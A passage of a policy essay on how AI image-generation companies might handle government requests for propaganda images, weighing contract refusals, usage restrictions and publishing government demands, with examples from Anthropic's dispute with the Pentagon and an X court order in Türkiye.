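An aide who is determined to deceive people will go elsewhere. The offer works better with staff who are careless or only wanted something dramatic. It doesn't address flattery that deceives nobody. The generator should also tell the aide what it has changed. OpenAI's generator replaced politicians with anonymous figures in 2024, which is a poor example for a company that objects to deception.

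A company that declines only official contracts doesn't have to work out who is asking, since a ministry has to name itself to sign one. A company could also accept the contract but forbid some uses, such as posters for schools. Anthropic had no way to check for secret surveillance, but parents and reporters can photograph posters. An image company could therefore learn of a breach from a newspaper, even if it could not see the ministry's requests.

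The ministry's staff could still open personal accounts or run an open-weight model, so refusing would mainly keep the company itself out of official propaganda. Turning the contract down at the start would be safer than arguing over restrictions once the government depended on the product. Even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, and a company that never signed has no software in government systems to remove. But offering to part on good terms may not prevent retaliation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth still tried to cut the company off from every military contractor.

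Companies can also publish what governments demand of them. In August 2026 an Istanbul court ordered X to block the account of the presidential candidacy office of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the city's jailed mayor. X blocked the account in Türkiye but challenged the order in court and posted a copy of it, according to Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu's candidacy account* (2026). An image company could likewise publish an order to block satire or a ministry's demand for an exemption from the company's rules.

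Publishing government demands works only for formal ones, which name their sender. The company rarely knows which ordinary requests come from a government, and publishing those requests would expose private users. Publication would not stop the leader from getting his picture from another generator, but voters might learn that he had pressured a company.

Publicity can also provoke a government. A Pentagon memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for treating it as a risk. Judge Lin later used that memo as evidence of retaliation, which helped the company win in California. But the appeals court was not persuaded that Anthropic's speech had caused its exclusion.

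A company that sets its rules before any leader asks can at least show that it didn't write them because of him. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top secret security clearance. Judge Lin counted this history as evidence that the restrictions alone had not caused the punishment. The same history didn't save Anthropic in the appeals court, so an image company shouldn't expect its published rules to protect it from a determined government.

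Rules set in advance would help more if several large companies adopted the same ones. A rule against unlabelled fake photographs of events, for example, would apply to every user and would not look like an attack on whoever was in office. The leader's staff could not get around the rule by switching to another of those companies' apps, though they could still download a model. The leader would also find it harder to punish all of the companies than just one, but might still punish one as a warning to the others.
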